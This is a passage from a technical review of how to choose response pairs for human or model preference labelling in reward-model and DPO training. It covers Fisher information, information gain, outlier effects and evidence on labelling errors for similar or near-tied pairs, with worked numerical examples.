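Let $y$ be 1 if the labeller prefers the first response and 0 otherwise, and let $p = \sigma(\mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathbf{z})$ be the probability that $y$ is 1. The log probability of the label is $y\log p + (1-y)\log(1-p)$, and its derivative with respect to the weights is $(y-p)\,\mathbf{z}$. The Fisher information is the average of this derivative multiplied by its own transpose. Since $p(1-p)$ is the variance of $y$, the result is

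$$\mathcal{I}(\mathbf{z}) = p(1-p)\,\mathbf{z}\mathbf{z}^{\top}$$

The first factor, $p(1-p)$, favours near-ties. It peaks at 0.25 for a tie and falls towards zero as the better response becomes certain to win. The second factor, $\mathbf{z}\mathbf{z}^{\top}$, grows with the square of the feature difference and is zero for identical responses. The two factors conflict if the only way to make a pair a near-tie is to make its responses more similar.

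This is always so when there is only one feature. If its true weight is 1, the quality gap equals the feature difference $d$, and the information in one label is $d^2p(1-p)$:

| Feature difference $d$ | Chance that the better response wins | $p(1-p)$ | Information per label | Labels needed for a standard error of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 55% | 0.248 | 0.01 | 10,100 |
| 0.5 | 62% | 0.235 | 0.06 | 1,700 |
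| 1 | 73% | 0.197 | 0.20 | 510 |
| 2.4 | 92% | 0.076 | 0.44 | 230 |
| 5 | 99% | 0.007 | 0.17 | 600 |

The most informative pair is one that 92% of labels would decide the same way. A label on it is worth more than seven labels on a pair with a difference of 0.5. Very large differences are less useful, because nearly every label is the same whether the weight is 1 or somewhat more. (This loss matters only if the developer wants to know the size of the weight. To find out merely whether people like or dislike the feature, a larger difference is always better.)

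Information peaks where the quality gap is about 2.4, so if a feature has a weight of 10, the best pair differs by only 0.24 on that feature. The developer has to estimate the weight to know which pair is best, which is one reason such methods use several rounds of labelling.

With many features, a pair can be distant and still be a near-tie, so the two factors no longer have to conflict. Suppose responses differ in accuracy, which has a known weight of 1, and in formality, whose weight is unknown but probably close to zero. The following pairs carry very different amounts of information about the weight of formality:

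- If the responses differ by 3 in formality and are equally accurate, the information is $3^2 \times 0.25 = 2.25$.
- If they differ by only 0.3 in formality and are equally accurate, it is $0.3^2 \times 0.25 = 0.02$.
- If they differ by 3 in formality and by 4 in accuracy, the more accurate response wins about 98% of the time, and the information is 0.16.

One label on the distant near-tie gives as much information as 100 labels on the close near-tie or 14 on the distant pair with the large gap. Each label on the distant near-tie is hard to predict, but the average can be used to estimate the weight of formality. The weight is about 0.28 if 70% of labels favour the formal response, while an even split means that formality makes little difference to quality.

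Shen and colleagues draw a similar conclusion from the formula, recommending pairs whose embeddings differ in many ways and whose rewards differ moderately. They compare a pair with an obvious winner to a chess game between a world champion and a beginner. The best pair in the formality example had no reward gap, but the developer also has to estimate how strongly quality affects the labels, which is impossible from exact ties alone. A good set of pairs would therefore include some with distant embeddings and nearly equal rewards, and some with a reward gap of around 2.4.

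They tested eight selection rules on two datasets and three language models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. D-optimal design, applied to the features just before the reward model's final layer, was among the best and most stable rules, as was a variant that takes earlier labels into account. These results favour D-optimal design more than Zhao and Jun's do, but the rule also did well early in Zhao and Jun's runs, so the difference may come partly from the number of labels. The survey *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) presents the Fisher-information approach as a principled alternative to rules of thumb.

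Shen and colleagues also found that labels were more useful when labellers could compare responses to different prompts. This fits the formula, since such responses can differ in more ways. But these comparisons would not help a developer who uses standard DPO, because the rescaling factor $Z(x)$ cancels only when both responses answer the same prompt.

The rules in this section favour different pairs, but apart from uncertainty sampling none of them would choose two nearly identical responses:

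| Selection rule | What it looks for | Pairs it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty sampling | A predicted probability near 50% | Near-ties, including identical responses |
| Maximum difference | The largest predicted quality gap | Pairs with an obvious winner |
| Design matrix | The largest spread of feature differences | Distant pairs, whatever their gap |
| D-optimal design | The largest determinant of the Fisher information | Distant pairs with a small or moderate gap |
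| Zhao and Jun's greedy rule | The interval that reaches furthest across zero | Unsettled pairs, and the more distant of two that differ in the same direction |

Shen and colleagues included the first four rules in their tests. All of the rules assume that the labels come from the people whose preferences the developer wants to learn. Using a language model as the labeller can break this assumption. *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (2026) shows that active selection can then expose errors that would have balanced out over the usual mix of pairs.

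### When identical options look like the best question

Researchers teaching robots from human preferences had already encountered the problem of identical options. In *Asking Easy Questions*, Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) examined volume removal, a popular rule for choosing questions. The robot keeps a set of hypotheses about what a person wants and asks the question whose answer should eliminate the most hypotheses.

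Their example is a household robot that needs to learn how fast to move when it reaches for a plate. Any speed from 0 to 10 metres per second is equally likely to be the right one. To divide that range in half, the robot shows a person movements at 4.9 and 5.1 metres per second and asks which is better. A perfectly precise answer would eliminate half the range, but people cannot see the difference between the two speeds.

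Bıyık and colleagues then proved that showing the same movement twice is an optimal question under volume removal, although the answer provides no information. Volume removal gives a question with $K$ options a score of at most $1 - 1/K$, or one half for two options. A question reaches this maximum if every option is equally likely to be chosen, and identical options are equally likely under every hypothesis. The researchers conclude that the rule had worked in practice because search programs usually failed to find this optimum and stopped at a more useful question.

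They replaced the rule with information gain, which they wrote as the difference between two uncertainties:

$$I = H(y) - \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{w}}\big[H(y \mid \mathbf{w})\big]$$

$H$ is entropy, which for two options is 1 bit when both answers are equally likely and 0 when one is certain. The first term measures how uncertain the robot is about the answer $y$. The second measures how uncertain the robot would still be if it knew the person's weights $\mathbf{w}$, averaged over all the weights it considers possible. A good question has a high first term and a low second term, which means the robot cannot predict the answer but the person can give it easily.

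This separates the two meanings of a 50% prediction. For identical options, both terms are 1 bit and the gain is zero. Now suppose that one hypothesis gives the first option an advantage of 3 and another, equally likely, gives the second option the same advantage. The robot's prediction is again 50%, but the person would choose their favourite about 95% of the time, and the gain is 0.72 bits out of a maximum of 1 bit for a question with two options. The gain falls to 0.16 bits if the advantage is 1, and to 0.007 bits if it is 0.2.

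Bıyık and colleagues compared information gain with volume removal in simulations of four tasks, including driving, tossing objects into baskets and reaching with a robot arm. The simulated users answered with random errors under a logistic model. With information gain, the robot learned their preferences faster in all four tasks, and the users gave fewer wrong answers. Adding an "about equal" option improved volume removal, but information gain remained better.

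They then tested both rules on people, with 15 participants in the driving and tossing simulations and 12 with a real robot arm. Each participant answered 15 questions from each rule in random order, without knowing which rule had produced them. Participants rated the questions from information gain as easier in every task. In driving and tossing, they were also significantly less likely to say they could not tell the options apart, and at the end they preferred the behaviour the robot had learned through information gain.

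The samples were small, and a robot's movements have far fewer relevant features than a written answer. Still, the study tested the trade-off directly by having people answer the questions, and the easier questions also led to better results. The gain required no separate penalty for difficulty, because the formula already includes the chance of an unreliable answer.

### If distant pairs are hard to compare

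All these calculations assume that the chance of an error depends only on the quality gap. People may also find it hard to compare two responses that have little in common, such as a short direct answer and a long essay. This would reduce the value of distant pairs.

Canal, Massimino and colleagues (2019), in *Active embedding search via noisy paired comparisons*, allow for this possibility. They represent items and a person's ideal as points in the same space, and assume that the person usually chooses the item closer to the ideal. A choice between two items then tests which side of their midpoint the ideal is on. For the robot, a choice between 4.9 and 5.1 metres per second tests whether the ideal speed is below 5, and so does a choice between 0 and 10.

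Which of these questions is better depends on how reliability changes with distance. Canal and colleagues consider three versions of the noise. In the simplest, the choice between 0 and 10 is much more reliable. A person whose ideal speed is 4 and who chooses correctly 88% of the time between 0 and 10 will choose correctly only 51% of the time between 4.9 and 5.1. The second version cancels the effect of distance, so both questions are equally informative. In the third, reliability falls steeply as the items become less alike, and an intermediate distance is better than a very small or very large one. Only this version gives a general reason to avoid very distant pairs.

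Canal and colleagues fitted the noise level to people's judgements of food similarity, which may not tell us much about comparisons between written responses. Their selection rules favour pairs where the predicted chance of choosing either item is near 50% and the items differ greatly in the direction where the person's ideal is most uncertain. The rules also adjust for how reliable the answer is. In simulations with 80 questions, they found the ideal more accurately than random selection did. Two older methods that ignored noise when choosing questions did worse than random selection, but they also estimated the ideal differently.

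### Features that change during training

Another limitation of the Fisher-information formula, which matters more for close pairs, is that it treats the features as fixed. Zhao and Jun kept them fixed in their main experiment by leaving the language model unchanged, but DPO and ordinary reward-model training adjust the whole network.

For the two accounts that date the Moon landing differently, $\mathbf{z}$ may be almost zero at first, in which case the formula gives a label on them almost no value. But training on that label could change the features so that the model separates 1969 from 1959. The results on hard negatives are evidence that this kind of learning works, because contrastive training changes the features, and it improved most when it combined nearby negatives with a correction for false negatives.

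So the formula probably undervalues close pairs with a large quality gap. It does not undervalue close pairs of nearly equal quality in the same way, because new features would not help if readers see no difference in quality.

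## Representativeness: when the selected pair is an unusual one

A developer can also waste a label on a question that rarely comes up. D-optimal design, for example, counts every reduction in uncertainty about the reward model's weights, even for features that rarely differ between responses. If a pair contrasts laundry advice in prose with the same advice in rhyming verse, the label shows how people feel about rhyme in laundry advice, which is of little use if the model almost never rhymes. Zhang and colleagues worry that close pairs are often of this kind.

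### Outliers in active learning

This concern comes from research on labelling single examples. When training a spam filter, for instance, uncertainty sampling may pick an odd email, such as a message half in Latin with a predicted 50% chance of being spam. Labelling it will do little to help the filter classify other emails. A delivery notice with a predicted 60% chance of being spam would be a better choice because it resembles thousands of others.

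The usual remedy is density weighting, which multiplies an example's informativeness by its average similarity to the whole pool:

$$x^* = \arg\max_x \; \phi(x)\left(\frac{1}{U}\sum_{u=1}^{U}\text{sim}(x,x_u)\right)^{\gamma}$$

Here $\phi(x)$ is the informativeness of example $x$ under some other rule, $U$ is the number of unlabelled examples, and $\gamma$ sets how much density matters. Suppose $\phi$ is entropy, which is 1 bit for the Latin email and 0.97 bits for the delivery notice, and their average similarities to the pool are 0.1 and 0.5. The Latin email scores slightly higher when $\gamma$ is 0, but the delivery notice scores higher, by 0.49 to 0.10, when $\gamma$ is 1. Rules that estimate how much a label would reduce errors over the whole pool don't need this factor, because labelling an isolated example hardly changes the total error.

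Labelled examples can also be unrepresentative as a set, even if no single example is odd. An undated set of lecture slides, *active learning*, describes a pool that falls into four groups, with 45%, 5%, 5% and 45% of the examples. The first few labels, chosen at random, probably come from the two large groups, so the first boundary falls between them. A rule that always labels the point nearest the current boundary then labels only points in that area. It ends up with 5% error however many labels it uses, although another boundary would give 2.5%. *Active Learning and Experimental Design with SVMs* similarly reports that it was important to label points at various distances from the boundary, but that including more of the near ones improved performance further.

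*Active Classification with Uncertainty Comparison Queries* (Cui and Sato, 2020) uses the examples nearest the decision boundary to help label all the others. Annotators first identify the most uncertain examples. They then compare each remaining example with this small reference set, and a majority vote decides its label. According to Cui and Sato's analysis, a set of 35 is large enough even if 40% of these comparisons are wrong. But most of the comparisons are between a borderline example and a clearer one, so the method doesn't support comparing similar examples.

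### When the outliers come in groups

The most thorough study of outliers in active learning, *Mind Your Outliers!* (Karamcheti, Krishna and colleagues, 2021), concerns visual question answering, where a model answers questions about photographs. It tested eight selection methods with five models on four datasets of about 4,000 to 900,000 examples. Each experiment started with 5% to 50% of the pool labelled, and each round added another 10% and retrained the model. The methods gave little or no improvement over random selection, and some did worse.

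To find out why, they trained on the full pool and recorded how much probability the model gave to the correct answer on each pass through the data. For 25–30% of the examples, this probability stayed low. The active methods picked many of these examples early, while random selection picked them only in proportion to their number. Karamcheti and colleagues then looked at 100 of the hard examples from each of two datasets, all of which fell into a few recognisable groups. Some required the model to read text ("What is the first word on the black car?") or to know facts not in the picture. Others were ambiguous, such as "What is on the shelf?" when the shelf held several objects.

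When the researchers removed half of the pool, mostly hard examples, the active methods became two to three times as label-efficient as random selection. The advantage was smaller when they removed a quarter of the pool, and smaller still when they removed a tenth. This is good evidence that the hard examples caused the failure. A developer could not use this procedure to save labels, because it uses the correct answers to identify the hard examples.

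These examples also pose a different problem from the email in Latin. They are common, making up at least a quarter of the pool, and they do harm because the models can't learn them. Density weighting might not exclude them, since each has many neighbours. Core-Set selection, one of the eight methods, selects examples far from those already labelled, and it kept picking the hard ones because they differed from the rest.

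In preference data, the closest counterpart is probably a large group of near-ties on which labellers' choices follow no pattern. Uncertainty sampling would keep selecting them, much as it did with the near-ties in Zhao and Jun's artificial data.

### What is unusual about a close pair

An isolated response cannot be part of the closest pair, because it is far from all the others. The closest pair usually comes from where the sampled responses cluster, which is often around the model's standard answer to the prompt. Both responses are then typical, and only the difference between them is unusual. For example, a label on the two accounts of the Moon landing that differ only in their closing phrase will hardly help with any other comparison.

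The premise holds better for small groups of odd responses that are nearly identical. A rule that selects the most similar pair will pick from such a group even if it is a small minority. For example, if a model gives three varied answers to a harmless question and two identically worded refusals, the refusals will be the most similar pair.

Very short answers have a similar advantage, because they are more likely to be exact duplicates. If two samples have a 90% chance of agreeing on each successive token, they will be identical 73% of the time when the answer is three tokens long, but only about 0.003% of the time when it is a hundred. A developer can remove exact duplicates before selection, but a simple filter will miss near-duplicates such as "Yes, you can" and "Yes, you can."

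The most distant pair is at least as exposed to odd responses. It takes two odd responses that resemble each other to produce an odd closest pair, but a single response unlike all the rest will usually end up in the most distant one. It might be off-topic, in the wrong language or cut off after a few words. If each response independently has a 10% chance of being odd, the probabilities are as follows:

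| Responses sampled | At least one is odd | At least two are odd |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (same as a random pair) | 19% | 1% |
| 5 | 41% | 8% |
| 20 | 88% | 61% |

Both risks increase with the number of responses, so a developer who samples more responses to get a better choice of pairs is also more likely to select an unusual pair. The table overstates the risk for both rules, since two odd responses may be odd in different ways, and an odd response may not stand out in the embedding. For example, a response that breaks off halfway can have almost the same average hidden state as a complete one.

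The consequences differ too. Labellers will nearly always reject an off-topic response, so the label is probably correct but soon becomes predictable. Labellers may have no reason to prefer one stock refusal over another, in which case the label is close to random.

Another reason to adapt density weighting is that preference optimisation is supposed to change which responses the model produces, whereas a spam filter handles roughly the same mix of emails before and after training. If one response in fifty is excellent, a label that favours it is valuable because the response is still rare. Labels on rare responses that exploit a flaw in the reward model are valuable too, since reinforcement learning may make those responses common. So the model's current responses are only a rough guide to which comparisons will matter later.

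### Three rules applied to five responses

Zhang and colleagues compare three selection rules with random choice. If $\mathbf{e}(y)$ is the embedding of response $y$, the closest and the most distant pair for a prompt are

$$\arg\max_{j \neq k}\,\cos\big(\mathbf{e}(y_j),\mathbf{e}(y_k)\big) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \arg\min_{j \neq k}\,\cos\big(\mathbf{e}(y_j),\mathbf{e}(y_k)\big)$$

The centroid rule is meant to find "the most representative response pair". It divides the responses into two clusters with K-means and selects the response nearest the centre of each. K-means starts from two provisional centres, assigns each response to the nearer one, moves each centre to the average of its responses, and repeats the last two steps until nothing changes.

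Suppose the prompt is "How long should I boil an egg?" and five responses are points in a plane, where distance represents dissimilarity. A and B are one-line answers at (0, 0) and (0, 1). C and D are step-by-step instructions at (4, 0) and (5, 1). E digresses into the history of poultry farming and lies apart from the others, either at (7, 3) or further out at (10, 6).

| Rule | E at (7, 3) | E at (10, 6) |
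|---|---|---|
| Closest | A and B | A and B |
| Most distant | A and E | A and E |
| Centroid | D, with A or B | C and E |

With E at (7, 3), the best division into two clusters is A and B against C, D and E. The centre of the larger cluster is at about (5.3, 1.3), and D is the nearest response to it. A and B are equally far from the centre of their cluster, so the choice between them is arbitrary. The pair selected by the centroid rule is therefore D with either A or B, which avoids both the outlier and the pair of near-duplicates.

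When E is at (10, 6), it forms a cluster by itself. E is then the response nearest its cluster's centre, so the rule must select it, along with C, which is nearest the centre of the other four. The centroid rule therefore protects against a mild outlier but not an extreme one.

With only three responses, the centroid rule gives no protection at all. Two of the three have to share a cluster. K-means tries to minimise the sum of squared distances to the centres, which is $d^2/2$ for two responses at a distance $d$ and zero for a response on its own. The best solution puts the closest two together, and the rule then selects the third response and one of those two, which are equally near their centre. So the rule excludes the closest pair and takes one of the other two pairs, and both of these contain the most isolated response. (K-means can also stop at a worse division, depending on where it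 starts.)

Zhang and colleagues tested the centroid rule on SHP2, a collection of Reddit posts and replies in which most prompts had three responses. They describe the rule with three responses as a mixture of the most distant and the random choice. The rule did best in those training runs, but this result cannot show that typical responses are better to label, because the rule could not select for them.

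### Rewarding typical responses and distance together

A rule by Jinnai and Honda (2024), in *Annotation-Efficient Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, is closer to density weighting. They sample up to 128 responses to a prompt, embed them with a model made for comparing sentences, and send the labeller the pair with the highest value of

$$s(y_1) + s(y_2) - \lambda\,u(y_1,y_2), \qquad s(y) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{y' \neq y} u(y,y')$$

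where $u$ is cosine similarity and $N$ is the number of responses. The first two terms favour responses that resemble many others, and the last one penalises pairs that resemble each other. With $\lambda$ at 0, the rule selects the two most central responses, which are often close to each other as well.

In the egg example with E at (10, 6), and with similarity falling in proportion to distance, a $\lambda$ of 0 selects C and D, 0.5 selects B and D, and 1 selects A and E. The outlier is selected again once the penalty is large enough, which in a large sample happens when $\lambda$ is about 1. If ordinary responses all have similarity $m$ to one another and an outlier has a lower similarity $q$ to all of them, a pair of ordinary responses scores higher than a pair with the outlier by $(1-\lambda)(m-q)$, which is positive only when $\lambda$ is below 1.

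In Jinnai and Honda's main experiment, training on the two most central responses gave worse results than training on random pairs, and adding the penalty removed this disadvantage. Being typical is evidently not enough to make a pair useful. How much typicality contributes is less clear, because they use centrality as a stand-in for quality. In tasks such as translation, the output most similar to the others tends to be good, so any benefit from the first two terms could come from better responses instead of more typical ones.

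### Choosing pairs or choosing prompts

All these rules choose among the responses to one prompt, so every prompt stays in the dataset. A developer can also rank all the pairs in a dataset by similarity and keep only some of them. This changes which prompts remain, and so which questions the trained model learns to answer.

Suppose that a dataset has one response pair for each of 10,000 prompts. In 3,000 cases the user asks for something harmful and both responses are refusals, with a similarity of around 0.95. For the other 7,000 prompts, the similarity is around 0.80. Refusal pairs would then make up 60% of the more similar half of the dataset, about 30% of a random half, and none of the less similar half. If a model trained on the less similar half turned out more helpful, the reason might be the missing harmful prompts rather than the lower similarity.

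Anthropic's dialogue data has only one pair per prompt, so Zhang and colleagues selected across prompts. They sorted about 42,000 harmlessness pairs and 44,000 helpfulness pairs by similarity and split each list in half. In an appendix they concede that the prompts in the distant half may have had other favourable properties, and they give this as the reason for their experiment on SHP2, where every selection rule starts from the same prompts. The SHP2 results are therefore better evidence about the effect of distance, because in the dialogue experiments the mix of prompts changed along with distance.

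The same difficulty affects *Alignment Data Map for Efficient Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis* (2025), which divides preference data into regions by the average score of the responses and how much the scores vary. One region consistently gave the lowest performance, and the paper suggests that excessive variability may hinder learning. That would be a reason not to always seek the largest contrast, but if the regions contain different prompts, the prompts may explain part of the result.

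*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested a method that selects both prompts and pairs during DPO. The method first selects the prompts with the highest entropy, estimated as the average negative log probability of the sampled responses. A response's negative log probability adds up over its tokens, so this measure will tend to favour prompts with long answers. From these prompts, the method then selects the pairs with the largest gap in implicit reward.

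Across tests of harmlessness, helpfulness and instruction-following, with models of up to 7 billion parameters, the method had no consistent advantage over random selection, and each round took about 20 times as long. Oh and colleagues suggest that the model's own responses are already varied and typical enough for random pairs to work well. In the one exception, Gemma 2B lost an average of 9.6 percentage points on general benchmarks after training on random pairs for the harmlessness task with one of the reward models, even though random selection keeps the usual mix of prompts and pairs. The results varied widely between runs, and the model lost nothing with active selection.

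### Whether anyone has measured it

No published experiment seems to have tested the outlier premise directly for preference pairs. Jinnai and Honda come closest, but their rule changes typicality, quality and distance together. Oh and colleagues tested only one active method and left selection for diversity to future work.

A direct test would compare pairs that have the same similarity and quality gap but differ in how typical their responses are for the prompt. A single reward model could label all the pairs, so that labelling errors would not affect the comparison. Researchers would then check how well models trained on these pairs predict preferences on ordinary pairs. An easier check would be to read a few hundred of the closest pairs in an existing dataset and count the refusals, duplicates and one-line answers. This would show how often the closest pair is unusual, but not how much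 that matters for training.

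## Labelling error: when people misjudge similar responses

The third premise in REAL is that people mislabel similar pairs more often than dissimilar ones. Most of the evidence for this concerns near-ties, pairs whose responses are almost equally good but not necessarily similar. One theory of choice predicts that similarity on its own makes two options easier to compare.

### Four reasons for an unwanted label

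A label may differ from the one a developer hoped for in at least four ways. Accounts of the Moon landing can illustrate all of them:

- Slip: the labeller fails to notice that one account dates the landing to 1959, and marks it as the better one.
- Forced choice on a tie: the accounts differ only in "came home safely" and "returned safely". The labeller has no preference, but the interface requires an answer.
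- Minority taste: most readers prefer the story in plain prose, while the labeller sincerely prefers the timeline in bullet points.
- Different criterion: the developer wants accuracy to come first, and the labeller marks a livelier account that contains a small mistake.

A developer can partly tell these apart by asking again:

| | The same labeller, asked again | Other labellers |
|---|---|---|
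| Slip | Usually corrects it | Mostly mark the other response |
| Forced choice on a tie | Picks at random again | Split about evenly |
| Minority taste | Makes the same choice | Mostly mark the other response |
| Different criterion | Makes the same choice | Split according to the criterion they apply |

Only a slip is a mistake by the labeller's own standards. Zhang and colleagues judge errors against the majority, so they also count minority tastes as errors. Their standard does not apply to a true tie, which has no majority.

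The Bradley-Terry model predicts split votes on near-ties. For a pair with a quality gap of 0.2, a reward model that learns to predict a 55–45 split is correct, so votes for the worse response do no harm as long as there are enough labels in total. These votes are errors only if the developer wants every label to match the majority.

Zhang and colleagues write that 30–40% of the pairs in existing human-labelled datasets are "incorrect and ambiguous". That figure combines several of the four problems, and agreement rates cannot separate them. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (Galatolo and Beloucif, 2026) cites an agreement rate of about 63% between annotators for HH-RLHF, the Anthropic dialogues in which Zhang and colleagues compared close and distant pairs. If every pair divides people in the same proportion, 63% agreement corresponds to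 a split of about 75 to 25, and a quarter of all labels go against the majority. But the rate would also be 63% if people agreed unanimously on 26% of the pairs and had no preference on the other 74%, in which case no label would go against a majority.

### GPT-4 as a second labeller

Zhang and colleagues tested the premise on text by having GPT-4 relabel pairs from HH-RLHF. They used embeddings from three language models to measure similarity, then drew 200 random pairs from the more similar half of the data, 200 from the less similar half, and 200 from the whole dataset as a baseline. GPT-4 agreed with the original labels least often on the similar pairs and most often on the dissimilar ones. They conclude that the similar half contains more wrong labels.

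This test varies similarity directly, but it has several weaknesses. With 200 pairs in each group, two agreement rates of around 65% would have to differ by about 9 percentage points for chance to be an unlikely explanation. The quality gap between responses was not controlled, so pairs of nearly equal quality could alone have produced the result. The two halves also contain different prompts, and the similar half may contain a disproportionate number of stock refusals.

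A further problem is that GPT-4 makes mistakes too. Suppose the human label matches the majority with probability $h$ and GPT-4's label does so with probability $g$. If their errors are independent, the two agree with probability

$$gh + (1-g)(1-h)$$

If human accuracy $h$ is 80% and GPT-4's accuracy $g$ is 90%, humans and GPT-4 agree on 74% of pairs. If close pairs reduce human accuracy to 65% and leave GPT-4's unchanged, agreement falls to 62%. It also falls to 62% if human accuracy stays at 80% and GPT-4's drops to 70%. A lower agreement rate on close pairs therefore cannot show that people found them harder.

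Galatolo and Beloucif give a reason to take this possibility seriously. They had five language models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters label pairs from HH-RLHF, and the models matched the human labels only 47–51% of the time, which is about chance. But the human labels contained a pattern that the models' judgements did not reflect. A linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a language model's hidden states as input, predicted 57–62% of the human labels correctly after training on just 500 labelled pairs. On UltraFeedback, where the labels came from GPT-4's scores, the largest model matched 71% of them.

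GPT-4 is a more capable judge than these small models, but its preferences may still differ from those of the people who labelled HH-RLHF. Galatolo and Beloucif also examined PRISM, a dataset that records each annotator's cultural background. The hidden states of chosen and rejected responses had clearly different averages in a pretrained model, but this difference was much smaller or absent in the version that had gone through preference training. They take this as a sign that preference-trained models are poor judges for people whose preferences differ from those the models learned. If so, relabelling with a model could make a minority taste, or any taste the model does not share, look like an error.

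### Human errors at different quality gaps

Studies with simulated robots avoid some of these problems, because a program can calculate which of two movements is better. In *S-EPOA*, Mu, Luan and colleagues (2024) had people watch pairs of 1.5-second clips and choose the one that better achieved a stated goal, such as running as fast as possible. The simulator gave each clip a total score on the task, called its return. Labellers judged 60 pairs at each of several differences in return, and their choices matched the simulator's scores less often as the difference shrank. The labellers were the researchers themselves, who knew the tasks and presumably also what they expected to find.

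*DAPPER* (Kadokawa, Frey and colleagues, 2025) also allowed labellers to decline to choose. Five participants watched a four-legged robot walk in two videos and picked the one closer to a reference video, or answered "Can't decide". They compared only the height and tilt of the robot's body. The 25 behaviours combined five heights, from 29 to 61 cm, with five tilts, from −8 to 8 degrees. Every participant answered the same 105 questions in random order.

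When the two videos were almost equally far from the reference, participants answered "Can't decide" about 60% of the time. They always made a choice when the difference in distance was above 0.4 on the researchers' scale. The choices they made were more than 80% accurate at every level of difference, and completely accurate above 0.3.

These figures let us roughly estimate how much error a forced choice adds. Suppose participants had guessed at random whenever they could not decide. At the lowest level, where the pairs are near-ties, 60% of answers would be guesses, half of them wrong, and about 20% of the remaining answers would also be wrong. Total accuracy would be about 62%, and nearly four fifths of the errors would come from guesses that participants had not wanted to make.

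Both studies varied the gap in quality between paired responses but did not control how similar the responses were. Kadokawa and colleagues explicitly distinguish quality from similarity, writing that people struggle when two movements are equally good or equally bad, even if the movements look different. For example, if the target is a height of 45 cm with no tilt, a robot crouching at 37 cm and one standing at 53 cm are equally far from the target but look clearly different.

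Their measure of accuracy also doesn't separate mistakes from differences in criteria. Participants could decide how much height and tilt mattered, but the scoring formula weighted them equally. For example, the formula rates a robot that is level but 8 cm too low as closer to the target than one that is at the right height but tilted by 6 degrees. A participant who cares more about height would reasonably choose the second.

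*CLARIFY* (Mu, Hu et al., 2025) repeated the comparison on three other simulated tasks and let people skip unclear pairs. People skipped less often and chose more accurately as the difference in return grew. This study also did not control for similarity. The three studies support the claim that near-ties in return cause errors, which the Bradley-Terry model already predicts, but they do not separately estimate the effect of similarity.

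### When the selection rule seeks out hard pairs

Labelling errors become more common when a selection rule selects pairs on which reward models disagree. In *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL*, Hejna and Sadigh (2022) tested such a rule with both simulated labellers and people. With simulated labellers, which don't tire or miss details, the rule helped on some tasks and made no difference on others. With people, the pairs it selected often looked identical, differing only slightly in the positions of the robot's joints. The researchers added an option to skip a pair and selected more pairs at random.

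A proof in S-EPOA offers one explanation. Mu and colleagues assume that each reward model estimates the return of each clip with a random error, and that all these errors are independent and equally large on average. The variance of the predicted preference across reward models is then approximately

$$\mu(1-\mu)\left(1-\frac{1}{t}\right)$$

where $\mu$ is the average predicted probability that the better clip wins, and $t$ is a constant above 1 that increases with the size of the errors. The variance is largest when $\mu$ is 1/2. The logistic function is steepest there, so a small error in an estimated return changes the prediction most. At a $\mu$ of 88%, the variance is less than half as large.

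Mu and colleagues describe this as a preference for similar clips, but their proof uses the difference in return. The assumption of independent errors fails when the clips themselves are alike. A reward model that overrates one of two nearly identical clips will overrate the other as well, so its errors cancel, and all the reward models will predict about 50%. Selecting pairs by disagreement should therefore favour near-ties between clips that the reward models can distinguish. This is compatible with what Hejna and Sadigh observed. Their reward models received exact joint positions, while people had to judge from what they could see, so options that are far apart for a model can look similar to a person.

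These errors can be frequent. In a test of CLARIFY, people labelled 100 pairs per run of a walking task, over three runs. When a rule based on disagreement selected the pairs, 67% of people's choices matched the simulator's scores, compared with 87% when CLARIFY selected them. People also gave a clear answer on 63% of pairs with CLARIFY, compared with 53% with the other rule.

CLARIFY selects pairs whose embeddings are far apart, but this is weak support for the premise that people misjudge similar responses, because distance in its embedding largely measures the quality gap. Mu and colleagues wanted clips with similar performance to end up close together, so they trained the embedding on earlier answers. Training moved two clips apart if people had been able to choose between them and together if people had skipped the pair. REAL uses a quite different, untrained measure of similarity.

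S-EPOA uses another compromise, selecting the pairs with the highest product of a disagreement measure and the expected difference in return. Mu and colleagues report that this outperformed rules based on disagreement alone in most simulated tasks. However, their simulated labeller answered at random when two returns were nearly equal and correctly in all other cases. The test therefore assumes that errors depend only on the difference in return, so the results cannot show whether similarity also matters.

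The benefit of distinguishable pairs is also hard to separate from the benefit of variety. Kadokawa and colleagues trained a robot controller from scratch in every round so that the movements being compared would differ more. Their method needed fewer labels than the standard one even when the simulated labeller could tell every pair apart.

### How likeness can make a comparison easier

In *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity*, Shubatt and Yang (2024) propose that the chance of a correct choice depends on the quality gap between two options divided by their dissimilarity. They credit the idea to Tversky and Russo (1969) and the mathematical form to recent work by He and Natenzon.

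When two options share most of their features, a person can compare only the few that differ. If the options differ in many ways, some differences will usually favour one option and some the other, so the person has to weigh the trade-offs.

Suppose that someone compares two options and forms an impression of which is better. Shubatt and Yang represent this impression as a number. It is 1 if the first option is better and −1 if the second is, plus random noise from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{\tau}$. The person picks the first option if the number is positive and the second if it is negative. A mistake happens when the noise is large enough to change the sign, so the chance of a correct choice is

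$$P(\text{correct}) = \Phi(\sqrt{\tau}), \qquad \tau = H\left(\frac{|v_1-v_2|}{d(y_1,y_2)}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function, $v_1$ and $v_2$ are the values of the options, and $d$ is the distance between them. $H$ can be any continuous, increasing function that is zero at zero. If $H$ squares the ratio, the chance of a correct choice is simply $\Phi$ of the ratio:

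| Quality gap | Distance | Ratio | Correct under the ratio theory | Correct under Bradley-Terry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 84% | 73% |
| 1 | 4 | 0.25 | 60% | 73% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 84% | 62% |

Squaring is only a convenient choice, and Shubatt and Yang prefer a more flexible curve, in which people still make occasional mistakes in the easiest comparisons. The choice of curve doesn't change which pairs are easier to judge. If two pairs have the same gap, the more similar pair is easier. Halving both the gap and the distance leaves the difficulty unchanged.

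For options with several features, they define the distance as the sum of all the differences, ignoring their direction:

$$d(y_1,y_2) = \sum_k |\beta_k(y_{1k}-y_{2k})|$$

Here $y_{1k}$ and $y_{2k}$ are the amounts of feature $k$ in the two options, and $\beta_k$ is how much that feature is worth. The quality gap adds up the same differences, but positive and negative differences cancel, so the ratio cannot exceed 1. It reaches 1 when one option is at least as good as the other on every feature, which Shubatt and Yang call dominance.

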